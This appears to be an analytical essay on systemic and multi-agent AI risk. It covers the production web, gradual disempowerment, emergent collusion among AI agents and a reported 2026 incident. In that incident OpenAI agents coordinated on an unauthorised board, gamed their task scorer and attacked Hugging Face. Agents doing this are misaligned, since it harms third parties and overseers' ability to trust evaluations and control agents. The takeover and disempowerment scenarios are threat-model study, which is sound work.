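In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a kind of process that might keep a dangerous structure going. A *robust agent-agnostic process* tends to play out whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so the process is robust. Different people may lead at different times, so it is also agent-agnostic. If you want to keep one person away from the restaurant, it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere.

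The process that worries Critch is the *production web*, which he presents as a story:

1. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing companies turn it into software that advises managers.
2. Managers find that the software can do almost all of their work. Firms that automate close deals faster and firms that don't fall behind, so every firm comes under pressure to automate.
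3. Mostly automated firms in materials, property, construction and utilities trade with one another and with robotic manufacturers, until the group no longer needs anyone outside it. One firm builds an assistant that can upgrade the management software itself.
4. Customers enjoy plentiful cheap goods, so it is hard to make a legal case that the firms are doing harm. The firms trade in digital currencies, which leave auditors little to examine. Even board members can't tell whether the firms serve people or merely appease them.
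5. By the time people agree that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend too heavily on the factories to shut them down, and the factories are too well defended. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies.

Critch then retells the story with different details but the same ending. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries relax their rules to attract the firms, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. He attributes the shared ending to competitive pressure, which he describes as a control loop that replaces slower methods of production with faster ones, wherever they are. Thomas Krendl Gilbert (tkgilbert online), who contributed to the idea, adds that roles and market structure, such as the presence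 of monopolies or unions, explain more than the choices of particular firms.

The effect of stopping one firm depends on how many others there are. Suppose that 20 firms compete, and that each has a 30% chance of handing its management over to software next year, whatever the others do. (These figures, like the others in the worked examples below, are invented.) The chance that at least one firm does so is 99.92%. If a regulator stops one of them, the chance is still 99.89%. But if there are only two firms, stopping one cuts the chance from 51% to 30%. The process is robust only while many other firms could take the place of one that drops out.

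Critch declines to call the production web an agent, and the story doesn't require it to be one. When countries loosen their rules one after another, each government is pursuing its own growth, even though it can look as if the web has found a way round an obstacle. The story depends on slower firms reliably losing out. A reviewer who later commented beneath Critch's essay doubts this, because large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may rebel.

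### Whether the owners would object

In the discussion that followed, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection. He thought the story assumed that the individual systems were misaligned from the start. Software that served a firm's owners would produce and invest a great deal to keep the firm competitive, but it should still hand over the proceeds when the owners asked. And long before the water ran out, an automated chief executive that served its board would explain where things were heading and look for a way to avoid it.

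Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition can lower it. In his example, the automated chief executive at first meets regularly with its board for correction. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act alone more often. It warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Each company's board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law may make an agreement harder to reach.

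Christiano wasn't persuaded. He regarded software that keeps its board satisfied from day to day, while drifting away from what the board really wants, as a textbook case of misalignment. The two disagree partly about what "misalignment" means and partly about a factual question, which is how much a firm loses by keeping people in charge.

Suppose a cautious firm and its rival start at the same size, and the cautious firm grows by 9.5% a year while the rival grows by 10%. After about 97 years, the rival has grown 10,000-fold and the cautious firm about 6,400-fold, so the cautious firm is still about two-thirds of its rival's size. Christiano expects differences of roughly this kind. If automation instead lets the rival grow by 50% a year while the cautious firm grows by 10%, the cautious firm falls to less than 5% of its rival's size within ten years. Critch agrees that supporting humans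 would cost little in the long run, but he expects firms and cultures that ignore human values to gain a decisive lead early on. Neither offered data on the size of the gap.

Carl Shulman, another participant, pointed out that governments can overrule firms. If governments have AI advisers that don't lie, he argued, the advisers will tell the leaders of the United States and China that they are about to die along with everyone else. A handful of powerful states could then force a slowdown, for much the same reason that they have avoided nuclear war. Critch still put the chance of human extinction this century through a gradual race to give up control at 10% or more, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single system. These were personal estimates from 2021.

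Shulman's point is strong when advisers can see a catastrophe coming, but weaker if each step leaves people comfortable and no adviser can identify which step matters.

### When institutions need people less

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a decline of this kind in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and cooperation, so they tend to fail if they treat people too badly. Kulveit and colleagues think we underestimate this dependence because we have never seen a society without it. As AI replaces people, both kinds of influence weaken.

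In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. People spend what they earn from work on things they want, so firms profit by making those things. If AI does more of the work, workers earn less, and firms have less reason to make what they would buy. Expectations can speed this up. Once people think software will soon do a job, they stop training for it, which makes the software more attractive to employers.

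This needn't make anyone poorer. Suppose people's total income rises from 100 to 150 while output rises from 100 to 1,000. People are better off, but their income is now only 15% of output. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. But if AI-run firms also bid up the price of land tenfold, people can buy only 15% as much land as before. In *absolute* disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

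The other 850, though, goes to whoever owns the firms. If the owners are a few wealthy people, the problem is inequality, which is serious but doesn't mean that humans in general have lost influence. That would require the owners to lose control of what they own, which brings back Christiano's question. Kulveit and colleagues answer that AI labour may be too fast and complex to oversee. They also mention an argument about the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. Few of those aristocrats became unable to buy food, so their history is a good precedent for relative decline but not for absolute disempowerment.

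States depend on people for taxes, administration and security. A government that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs soldiers has to worry that they may refuse its orders. AI could instead provide revenue, surveillance and eventually weapons. The closest existing parallel is the *rentier state*, which lives on income such as oil revenue and can keep the loyalty of its elites and army without taxing its citizens.

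This evidence is suggestive, but Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were well established before it found oil. Pensioners don't fit the argument well either. They do little paid work and don't serve in the army, yet many governments treat them well because they vote. So elections can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need, at least while most other citizens still work. Nobody knows whether elections would still protect people if the state needed almost nobody's labour.

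Culture depends on people to practice and spread it. A custom that ruins everyone who follows it usually disappears along with its followers, which limits how harmful a lasting custom can be. If AI systems came to write, recommend and read most of what circulates, an ideology could spread without human followers, and this limit would no longer apply.

Kulveit and colleagues see an early sign of this in "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, another company's model. The harm was small, and it was mostly people who spread the pattern. The case is therefore evidence that machines can preserve a cultural pattern, but not that the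 pattern could spread without people.

### How losses in one system reach the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that an economy can influence the state as well as be influenced by it, so even a well-run state might not correct an economy that had stopped serving people. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both laws and public attitudes.

A remedy can also create a new problem. Suppose the government taxes AI firms and pays every citizen an income. That prevents poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their taxes. They would have little bargaining power if it later turned against them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a simpler pathway, in which AI displaces workers who then can't afford to meet their basic needs. Income payments would prevent that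 last step, but they wouldn't resolve the concern in *Gradual Disempowerment* about who holds power over whom once the payments begin.

Mutual reinforcement doesn't always end in disaster. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each point lost in one system causes a loss of half a point in the other. People then lose 5 points of influence over the state, another 2.5 over the economy, and so on, for a total loss of 20 points. If each point lost instead causes a loss of 1.1 points in the other system, every round is larger than the last, and the losses continue until people have no influence left. The argument for a permanent catastrophe depends on the second case. Kulveit and colleagues describe many channels through which losses spread but don't estimate how strong those channels are.

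Opposition would weaken those channels, but Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that this class of scenarios leaves it out. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues model only feedback that reinforces the danger, and so describe a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful resistance. People also act on what they expect, so a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of replacement by AI might lead people to organise long before most of them have lost anything. Jedlička uses *social singularity* to mean an abrupt social change caused by anticipating very advanced AI, whether or not it ever arrives.

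The complaint is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms against overly autonomous AI. They call such limits stopgaps, since a country that adopts them loses wealth and power to countries that don't. But they don't explain when resistance would succeed, and it has often succeeded in the past. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect the future to branch, but they are weaker reasons to expect it to go well, since a violent conflict over AI could itself end with a government that no longer answers to its citizens.

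According to Kulveit and colleagues, disempowerment doesn't require any "agentic action by AIs", because people and institutions following local incentives are enough. The economy and the culture don't have to be agents either. However, the claim that people could never regain their influence also requires a process that resumes after people interrupt it, like Critch's control loop. The state is a partial exception, because it is already a group agent. In the worst case Kulveit and colleagues describe, the state pursues its own persistence against its citizens, so an analyst would have good reason to ask what it is aiming for.

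### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

Loss of influence is one way in which slow change could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes another. Kasirzadeh says most writers assume a *decisive* risk, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. In the best-known example, a superintelligent machine with the goal of making paperclips kills people to stop them from switching it off. Her *accumulative* hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions could weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her main scenario, as Jedlička summarises it, the disruptions include manipulation, security threats, mass surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights.

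Small changes can combine into a large one if safeguards back each other up. Suppose that a cyberattack on the banks leads to collapse only if backup payments, emergency services and public trust in official advice all fail. If each has an independent 1% chance of failing, all three fail one time in a million. If AI-related harms raise each chance to 20%, all three fail eight times in a thousand, which is 8,000 times as often. Any one of these increases alone would make collapse only 20 times as likely, so an analyst who assessed them separately could miss most of the danger. The attack that causes the collapse need not be worse than earlier ones that society survived.

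This mechanism requires less of the large-scale pattern than the production web does, because the disruptions can be unrelated and nothing has to keep them on course. The damage only has to build up faster than people repair it. Restoring any one safeguard would therefore help at once, while stopping one firm in the production web's crowded industry would achieve almost nothing. Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in collapse, whereas a gradual loss of human influence could leave society orderly and prosperous but give people no say in it.

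The weak point of the accumulative hypothesis is the threshold at which society becomes too fragile. Kasirzadeh does not set its value and leaves that to other work. Until somebody sets it, almost any harm from AI can count as a step towards catastrophe, and many years without a collapse wouldn't count against the hypothesis. Researchers could at least check whether particular safeguards, such as backup payment systems, are getting worse and whether they recover after a shock.

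### Emergent risks among interacting systems

Some large-scale harms could arise much faster, when AI systems deal directly with one another. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) studies risks from *emergent* behaviour, which comes from the interaction of a system's components and can't be deduced from any component alone. It draws on Jochen Fromm's typology, which classifies emergence by its feedback, and gives examples of the first three types. In Type I, the parts affect the whole without being affected by it. The five banks' shared errors are of this type, because the total number of refusals doesn't change how the software scores anyone. Type II adds feedback from the whole to the parts, as in a bank run, where each withdrawal makes other customers more anxious. In Type III, several feedback loops operate at once.

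Darius and colleagues develop two scenarios. The first is a smart grid, an electricity network in which AI agents manage and trade power. They identify four patterns that could emerge there: herding among trading agents, which makes prices volatile; tacit collusion; chaotic markets caused by interactions between different kinds of agents; and communication that nobody designed. The second is social welfare, where norms that emerge among agents could amount to an implicit system of social scoring.

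To see how herding might work, suppose that home energy agents charge batteries when power is cheap and stop when it is expensive. If demand is unexpectedly high, the price rises and the agents all cut back. If they cut back too far, the price falls and they all start charging again. Let $x_t$ be the gap between actual and expected demand in round $t$, and $h$ the percentage of homes with such an agent. A simple version is

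$$x_{t+1} = -k\,x_t, \qquad k = 0.03\,h$$

When 30% of homes have an agent, *k* is 0.9. A surprise of 50 megawatts then leads to a shortfall of 45, followed by an excess of about 40, and the swings die away. When 40% of homes have an agent, *k* is 1.2, and the same surprise leads to swings of 60, 72 and 86 megawatts, reaching 124 by the fifth. The swings grow once more than one home in three has an agent. Every agent follows the same rule above and below that threshold, so each would pass the same safety test.

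We can easily calculate the swings from the agents' rule, their number and the way prices respond. The swings are "emergent" only in the sense that we can't learn about them from one agent, much as we couldn't work out the credit committee's decision from one member's votes. The grid isn't pursuing anything. At 40% it isn't even a stable process, and this instability causes the harm.

Tacit collusion comes closer to collective agency. Suppose two power companies use pricing programs, and each program learns that if it cuts its price, the other will too. Both then keep prices high without exchanging a message. A regulator could predict their prices quite well by treating the pair as a single profit-maximising seller. But if one program could offer secret discounts, it would take its rival's customers, and the pair has no procedure for preventing that. The prediction would fail in cases like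 this, where the companies' interests diverge. To bring prices down, the regulator has to find out how each program responds when the other cuts its price, but doesn't have to decide whether the pair is an agent.

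## What populations of AI agents have been observed to do

Researchers can rerun a population of AI agents with one rule changed, which nobody can do with a credit market. Several have built small societies of language models to see what happens in them. Each agent is usually a copy of a model with its own instructions and record of past events. A pattern in such a population might be a property that no member has, a sign that the population is itself an agent, or just many copies doing the same thing.

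### Conventions that nobody chose

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), language models play a naming game. At each step, two agents drawn at random from a population of 24 each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gain points if the letters match and lose points if they don't. Each agent sees the results of its own last five games. The points give it a reason to match its current partner, but its instructions don't mention a population, so it has no reason to seek general agreement.

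The agents still reached general agreement. The models were three versions of Meta's Llama and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and with every model except the oldest, Llama 2, the whole population had settled on one letter by the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 agents and populations choosing from 26 letters also reached agreement. By Dennett's test this agreement is a real pattern, because recording 24 free choices among ten letters takes about 80 bits, while naming one shared letter takes just over three.

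Some letters won far more often than others, even with Llama 2 and Claude, whose agents showed no significant preference on their first move. If agents have no favourites, each letter should win equally often. Ashery and colleagues call the result a collective bias that can emerge without individual bias.

To find the cause, they cut the list to two letters, which were M and Q in the case they report in detail. Agents almost always kept their letter after matching their partner and almost always switched after failing to match. A preference for M appeared at the third move. After one particular history of two failures, agents chose M 85% of the time. After the same history with M and Q swapped, they chose Q only 45% of the time and M 55%. If the two histories are equally common, these agents choose M about 70% of the time overall. M then turns up in more successful games, which makes agents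 more likely to use it again.

So the agents are "without individual bias" only when their memory is empty. Each agent leans towards M, but only after certain histories. An engineer could in principle detect this by testing one agent on every possible history. With two letters and two past games there are only 16 histories, but with ten letters and five games there are ten billion. The population's bias depends on its members' dispositions, much as the credit committee's decision depended on its members' answers, but testing a newly started agent won't reveal that bias.

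After a population had settled on a letter, Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used the rival letter. A large enough minority of these agents switched everyone else to the rival, and overturning a naturally popular letter took a larger minority than overturning an unpopular one. A settled convention therefore resists disturbance, as a marble at the bottom of a bowl does, but the population has no other way to keep its letter if that resistance fails. The convention is a collective property, and explaining the results doesn't require treating the population as an agent.

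### Groups whose members must differ

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a puzzle that, unlike agreeing on a letter, agents can't solve by all doing the same thing. Ten agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

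Suppose the target is 300 and the guesses add up to 325. If all ten agents respond to "too high" by cutting their guesses by five, the total falls to 275. If they then all add five, it returns to 325, and this can go on forever. If only five agents had cut their guesses, the group would have hit the target.

Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, an OpenAI model. A third of the groups had plain instructions, and another third gave each agent an invented persona. The rest had personas and an instruction to think about what other agents might do. One of Riedl's tests for whether a group is more than a set of individuals is

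$$S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})$$

Here V is the group's total error, X_k is member k's guess, and I is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity saves in describing another. The score is positive if the group's present error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each member's guess gives on its own.

In two invented extreme cases, V has two equally likely values and always keeps its current value. If V depends on whether two agents' random choices differ, neither choice alone predicts V, and the score is 1 bit. If ten copies all make the same choice and V is that choice, each copy predicts V perfectly, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9 bits, even though the group is very predictable.

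Only about 3.5% of Riedl's groups passed this test individually with a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the roughly 5% that a well-calibrated test would produce by chance. The pooled results are much stronger. After correction for known biases, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions, though the evidence was weakest for the groups told to think about others (p = 0.02). Groups like these probably tend to have some joint structure, but one couldn't use these results to show that any particular group is integrated.

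The instructions made a clearer difference on other measures. Members of the groups told to think about others took on more distinct and stable roles, such as guessing consistently high. Some agents drew on their personas, and one cited its experience of "corraling cattle" to justify starting near the middle. Only the groups told to think about others typically contained trios whose guesses jointly predicted the group's next error. But the best pair within a trio predicted about as much as the whole trio, which suggests that members mostly adjusted to the shared feedback rather than forming more complicated combinations.

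Riedl describes the groups with the third set of instructions as integrated and goal-directed. This reasonably describes how their guesses fitted together, but the instructions gave every member the same goal, so we don't need to attribute a further goal to the group. These groups also didn't solve the puzzle significantly more often than the others. A more demanding experiment would freeze the guess of a member who usually guesses high. If another member took over the role of guessing high, that would be better evidence of organisation than if the other nine all raised their guesses together.

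The result also depends on the model. Agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, mostly kept oscillating, while those running Qwen3, a reasoning model from Alibaba, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about how to coordinate. Riedl tested only this one puzzle. He also warns that such joint structure arises in very simple systems and isn't evidence of sophisticated thought.

### Collusion and drift

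Riedl's groups had a harmless goal. In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) warn of what they call *agentic alignment drift*, in which agents that each look aligned in isolation collude when they interact. They cite market experiments in which language models, without being told to, divided up products or competed less. Their own test case, in a companion paper, is a *Cournot market*, where sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises.

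Two sellers can earn more by colluding, but each then has an incentive to cheat. Suppose each unit costs £10 to make, and the price is £100 minus £1 for every unit the two sellers make in total. If each seller maximises its own profit, taking the other's output as given, each makes 30 units, sells them at £40 and earns £900. If both cut back to 22.5 units, the price rises to £55 and each earns £1,012.50. But if one then raises its output to 33.75 units, it earns about £1,139 while the other's profit falls. Collusion therefore lasts only if each seller expects the other to retaliate.

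As with the two power companies' pricing programs, high prices would be a collective property of the two sellers. We could test whether the pair is more than two separate strategies by giving the sellers a chance to cheat in secret. The word "drift" is slightly misleading here, since neither seller's aim has to change. Each may be serving its owner exactly as intended while consumers pay more, so whether it counts as aligned depends on whom we think it should serve.

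*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) simulates a population of AI agents whose principles change. The population consists of 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops, and the language model gpt-6-luna makes each farm's decisions. A barley farm and a hops farm must trade to make beer. Each farm then decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in expansion. In every round, 40 farms die, and the farms that invested most are the most likely to acquire the replacements, which inherit the acquiring farm's written "constitution". Farms also revise their constitutions after each round, and there is a 25% chance that one principle is rewritten from scratch.

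All the farms in a run start with the same constitution. Chassang ran each version ten times for 100 rounds.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Beer given to humans | Beer produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give at least half to humans | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Also refuse farms that aren't selective about their own partners | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
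| The same, but relax the rules when sharing is rare | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

By the last 20 rounds, farms that had started with any of the first three constitutions gave away only about 6% of their beer. Many constitutions still mentioned humans, but advice about seeds and growth had gradually weakened or displaced the commitment to share.

Selection alone could cause much of this. Suppose 99 farms give away half their beer, one gives away nothing, and every trade succeeds. The selfish farm invests twice as much as each other farm, so it wins twice as many of the replacements. On average, farms like it become a majority after 15 rounds, even if nobody rewrites a constitution.

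Refusing to trade with selfish farms helps while those farms are rare, because they have almost nobody else to trade with. But in Chassang's simplified model, strict farms that give away half their beer lose ground once more than a third of all farms are selfish. At that point the selfish farms have enough other selfish farms to trade with and can invest everything they make. This is why the constitution that relaxes its rules did best, though its farms also shared less over time.

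The decline happens to the population as a whole and nobody decides on it, so it is a good example of selection producing a result without any agent wanting it. The history of banks or cactuses might be another. Real AI populations might drift at a different speed. Chassang set high death and mutation rates to speed up the simulation, and let every farm read its partner's constitution before trading. But a firm's AI agents might have private instructions, and its owners might notice if the agents rewrote them.

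### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented large population of AI agents outside a designed social experiment formed by accident. On July 7, 2026, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each agent was supposed to work alone. The test's designers estimated that the required method wouldn't work on 30–40% of the targets. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other.

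In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated a population of AI agents for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the software that scored their tasks worked so that they could fool it.

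Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They used handles, asked questions, offered help and addressed replies to particular agents. On July 9, one agent created a personal mailbox, but nobody wrote to it. A few hours later another agent created one, apparently independently, and the practice spread. Late in the incident, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message.

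They also divided up the work. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board, then assigned hundreds of tasks to others. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents' records, investigators found nine agents that had received work that could be traced back to it. Other agents coordinated the attack on Hugging Face, and many agents specialised in particular parts of that attack.

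In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, a classifier found that 97 were interested in the scoring software and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Only 25 had a direct assignment or mentioned a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. These categories overlap, and the investigators didn't have time to check them carefully.

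The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. They warn that the model may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were, so the message counts are more reliable than the accounts of why agents did things. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, but the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

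### Whether the board was an agent

Treating the whole population as one agent that wanted to fool the scorer predicts a lot of what it did. When one approach stalled, agents tried others, and the attack on Hugging Face grew out of that search. This looks like working around an obstacle, which is evidence of a goal. But the agents with impossible tasks each already had that goal, so treating them as separate agents that read each other's messages predicts the same behavior.

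Cases in which a member's interests conflicted with the group's are more informative. Some agents agreed to experiments that risked ruining their own task to get information for the others. One agent with a large budget left hesitated to give up its chance of success, but agreed after others urged it to sacrifice itself. An observer who assumed that each agent cared only about its own score would have predicted these choices incorrectly.

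Still, we can explain these sacrifices without a collective agent. Several of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their chances by seeing an answer they weren't supposed to have, so they thought they had little to lose. The agents may also have had a general tendency to help other agents. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some circumstances.

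The population as a whole had no procedure for reaching decisions. Anyone who found the board could post on it, and nobody could bind the others. Some small teams came closer to being group agents. In one, a shared file went missing and the agent responsible for it didn't respond to messages. A teammate looked up what the team had done in an earlier case, announced a countdown so that others could object, and then replaced the file. When the responsible agent came back, it thanked its teammate for taking over and said it would hold off on making changes and keep watch. The team had roles, precedents and a way to act when a member was absent, though it lasted a few days at most.

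Elsewhere the same customs were little more than a formality. One agent announced a riskier plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Other agents ignored requests to hold off or changed shared files without warning, and some of the plans failed. So it makes sense to attribute decisions to a few teams, but much less to attribute them to all 1,200 agents as a group.

The enactivist conditions are even harder for the population to meet. It didn't control its own boundary, because newcomers could start posting, and it couldn't keep its members running. Early on July 12, a large fraction of them stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the population shut them down. But the board's customs outlasted some of its members, and in this respect the board was more like a language than an organism. A later group of agents found the board and began signing messages too.

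The group responded poorly to moral reasons. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part. In another case, an agent asked the others for consent before emailing a researcher to request access to some data, and ethical objections stopped the plan. This is a small example of a group responding to a moral reason, but hundreds of its members were breaking into a company at the time, so the group still fell far short of the control that a responsible group needs.

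### Many copies or one collective

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and all or nearly all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the apparent teamwork may therefore have been copies in the same situation independently having the same idea, as seems to have happened with the mailboxes. Copies may also understand each other unusually easily. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents understood very terse messages that seemed to lack necessary context, and suggest that this may be because the agents were so alike and had similar tasks.

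One of the investigators wrote about the incident for the blog Planned Obsolescence. A commenter on a repost of the essay offered a simpler explanation, that perhaps the system was just trying very hard to complete its task and found it useful to communicate and to influence the evaluator. This may well explain why so many agents joined in, but it doesn't explain how they came to do different jobs.

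Suppose 20 agents face 20 equally useful jobs. If they are identical copies that always make the same choice, they all pick the same job and leave 19 undone. If they choose independently at random, they leave about seven undone on average. If they coordinate, they can cover all 20. A supervisor who counted only working agents would see 20 in every case. The agents on the board seem to have been somewhere between random choice and full coordination, since they specialised but also complained about duplicated work.

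The timing of the attack also suggests that similarity alone doesn't explain it. About 20% of the agents on the board were participating when one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, participation rose above 90%. The agents' model and original instructions hadn't changed, so the messages must have mattered. But this doesn't prove teamwork, because copies that read the same news might all react to it in the same way, as depositors do when they hear that a bank is failing. When reactions are correlated like this, many copies vary much less in their behavior than the same number of independent agents would, as with the 10,000 financial assistants.

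What agents did after reading the same message would be better evidence. If they took up different jobs that fitted together, they were coordinating. Riedl's score could help measure this in the board's records, given a suitable measure of progress, because identical reactions lower the score. Researchers could also compare how readily the two models joined the attack. The investigators' main collection had 1,074 records from the unreleased model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If agents of both models joined at similar rates and filled each other's roles, it would be hard to attribute this to their being copies of one model, though two models from one company may still have similar training.

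Even good evidence of coordination wouldn't show that the population was a single agent. Deciding that would require new experiments:

- Run the same agents with and without the message board, to see how much of the behaviour appears in isolation.
- Give some agents tasks they can complete honestly. If they abandon those tasks to follow the board's plans, the board's aims predict their behaviour better than their own do.
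- Remove only the coordinators, and check whether others take over their roles and continue the same projects. All eleven of the attack's main coordinators had stopped by early July 12, but so had many other agents, so the drop in activity that followed doesn't settle this.
- Let one agent learn that a belief shared by the whole board is false, then see whether the correction spreads and the plans change.

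The last experiment matters because the board had a false belief of this kind. Early on, its members found an answer that would have earned them a passing score, but they didn't use it because they thought the scorer would read their records and disqualify them. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agent that started the board passed this mistake on to its successor, which organised hundreds of agents around the mistaken belief. Chassang sees this as an idea spreading through the population somewhat as a gene does. A group agent can also be wrong for a long time, but it needs some way for one member's discovery to change what the group does. The board could spread a discovery very quickly, as it did with the attack, but it is unclear whether it could also have abandoned a mistake.

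Where the behaviour came from also affects which tests could detect it. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to establish whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. If training made every copy inclined to join any group it found, testing one copy with a simulated message board might reveal much of the danger in advance. But if the inclination appeared only after hundreds of agents had built up shared tools and plans, a test of one copy would miss it. OpenAI has since deactivated the main model and restricted access to it, so outside researchers would have to run these tests on other models, which may behave differently.

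## Whether AI risk analysis should move to the larger scale

Deactivating a model, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face, is a remedy for one system at one company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned against dismissing the attack as one company's failure, because similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If he is right, AI risk analysts should look beyond single systems. It is less clear how far they should look, or how much of their work on single systems they should give up to do so.

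### Add, prioritise or replace

The most modest proposal is to add the larger scale and keep testing single systems as before. An essay on anticipatory ethics from the Knight First Amendment Institute takes roughly this position, arguing that a technology's effects depend on the society that adopts it as well as on the technology. For example, early writers about the internet predicted that recommendation algorithms would trap people in echo chambers because the algorithms were capable of it, but the actual effects were much more complicated. The essay also treats design as an unusually good way to influence AI's effects, because ethicists can help decide how an AI agent behaves, whereas they usually can't adjust a drug's side effects. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also add to existing analysis, setting a structural perspective on risk beside accident and misuse.

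A stronger proposal is that researchers should give the larger scale priority when they divide up their time and money. Andrew Critch, who described the production web, comes closest to this view, because he was more worried about a gradual race to give up control than about a takeover by a single system.

The strongest proposal would replace the analysis of single systems with analysis at the larger scale. *The AI Frontier*, a chapter of *The Shape of Experience*, comes closest to this by asking which agentic patterns will emerge from AI, people and institutions together, but it still relies on analysis of single systems. It asks whether an AI system can perceive people as beings with values at all, and warns that a system that can't might harm them without registering the harm. It looks for the answer in the system's design, particularly in whether the system can act on the world and observe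 the consequences.

Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in a catalogue of AI safety research, describes a programme to develop "alternatives to agent-level models of alignment", and lists Richard Ngo and Jan Kulveit among the people behind it. The programme covers drives inside a single AI as well as economies and cultures, so it does not simply replace the study of single AIs with the study of larger systems. The catalogue estimates that the equivalent of five to ten full-time staff work on it. Because so few people do, one can favour hiring ten more without believing that the larger scale matters more overall.

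### What a shift would catch

The main argument for a shift is that aligning every system may not align the whole. Suppose that 50 hospitals each use 100 doses of a drug a week, and that each has an AI purchasing agent with instructions never to run out. The manufacturer can make 5,500 doses a week, which is normally enough. Then a rumour of a shortage spreads, and every agent orders two extra weeks' supply. Orders that week come to 15,000 doses. If the manufacturer fills them in order of arrival, 18 hospitals get everything they asked for, one gets a third of it and 31 get nothing. (This example is invented, as are the other worked figures below.)

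Each agent did what its hospital wanted and, like the home energy agents, would pass a test if examined alone. A defender of single-system work could reply, much as Paul Christiano did to Critch, that a capable enough assistant would warn its hospital that everyone was about to hoard and suggest sharing. That helps if the hospitals can enforce an agreement, but otherwise an honest assistant would still advise ordering early. So aligned systems might make coordination easier, but someone, such as a manufacturer that rations the drug, has to provide the mechanism.

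Systems that obey their owners perfectly could also help a small group take power from everyone else. Sceptics ask what method of alignment could work for one person but not for a firm or a government. If there is none, the remaining problem is the old political one of making firms and governments answer to the public, and AI researchers may have no special skill at that. This is a fair challenge to a larger technical research programme, but it doesn't make the problem less important.

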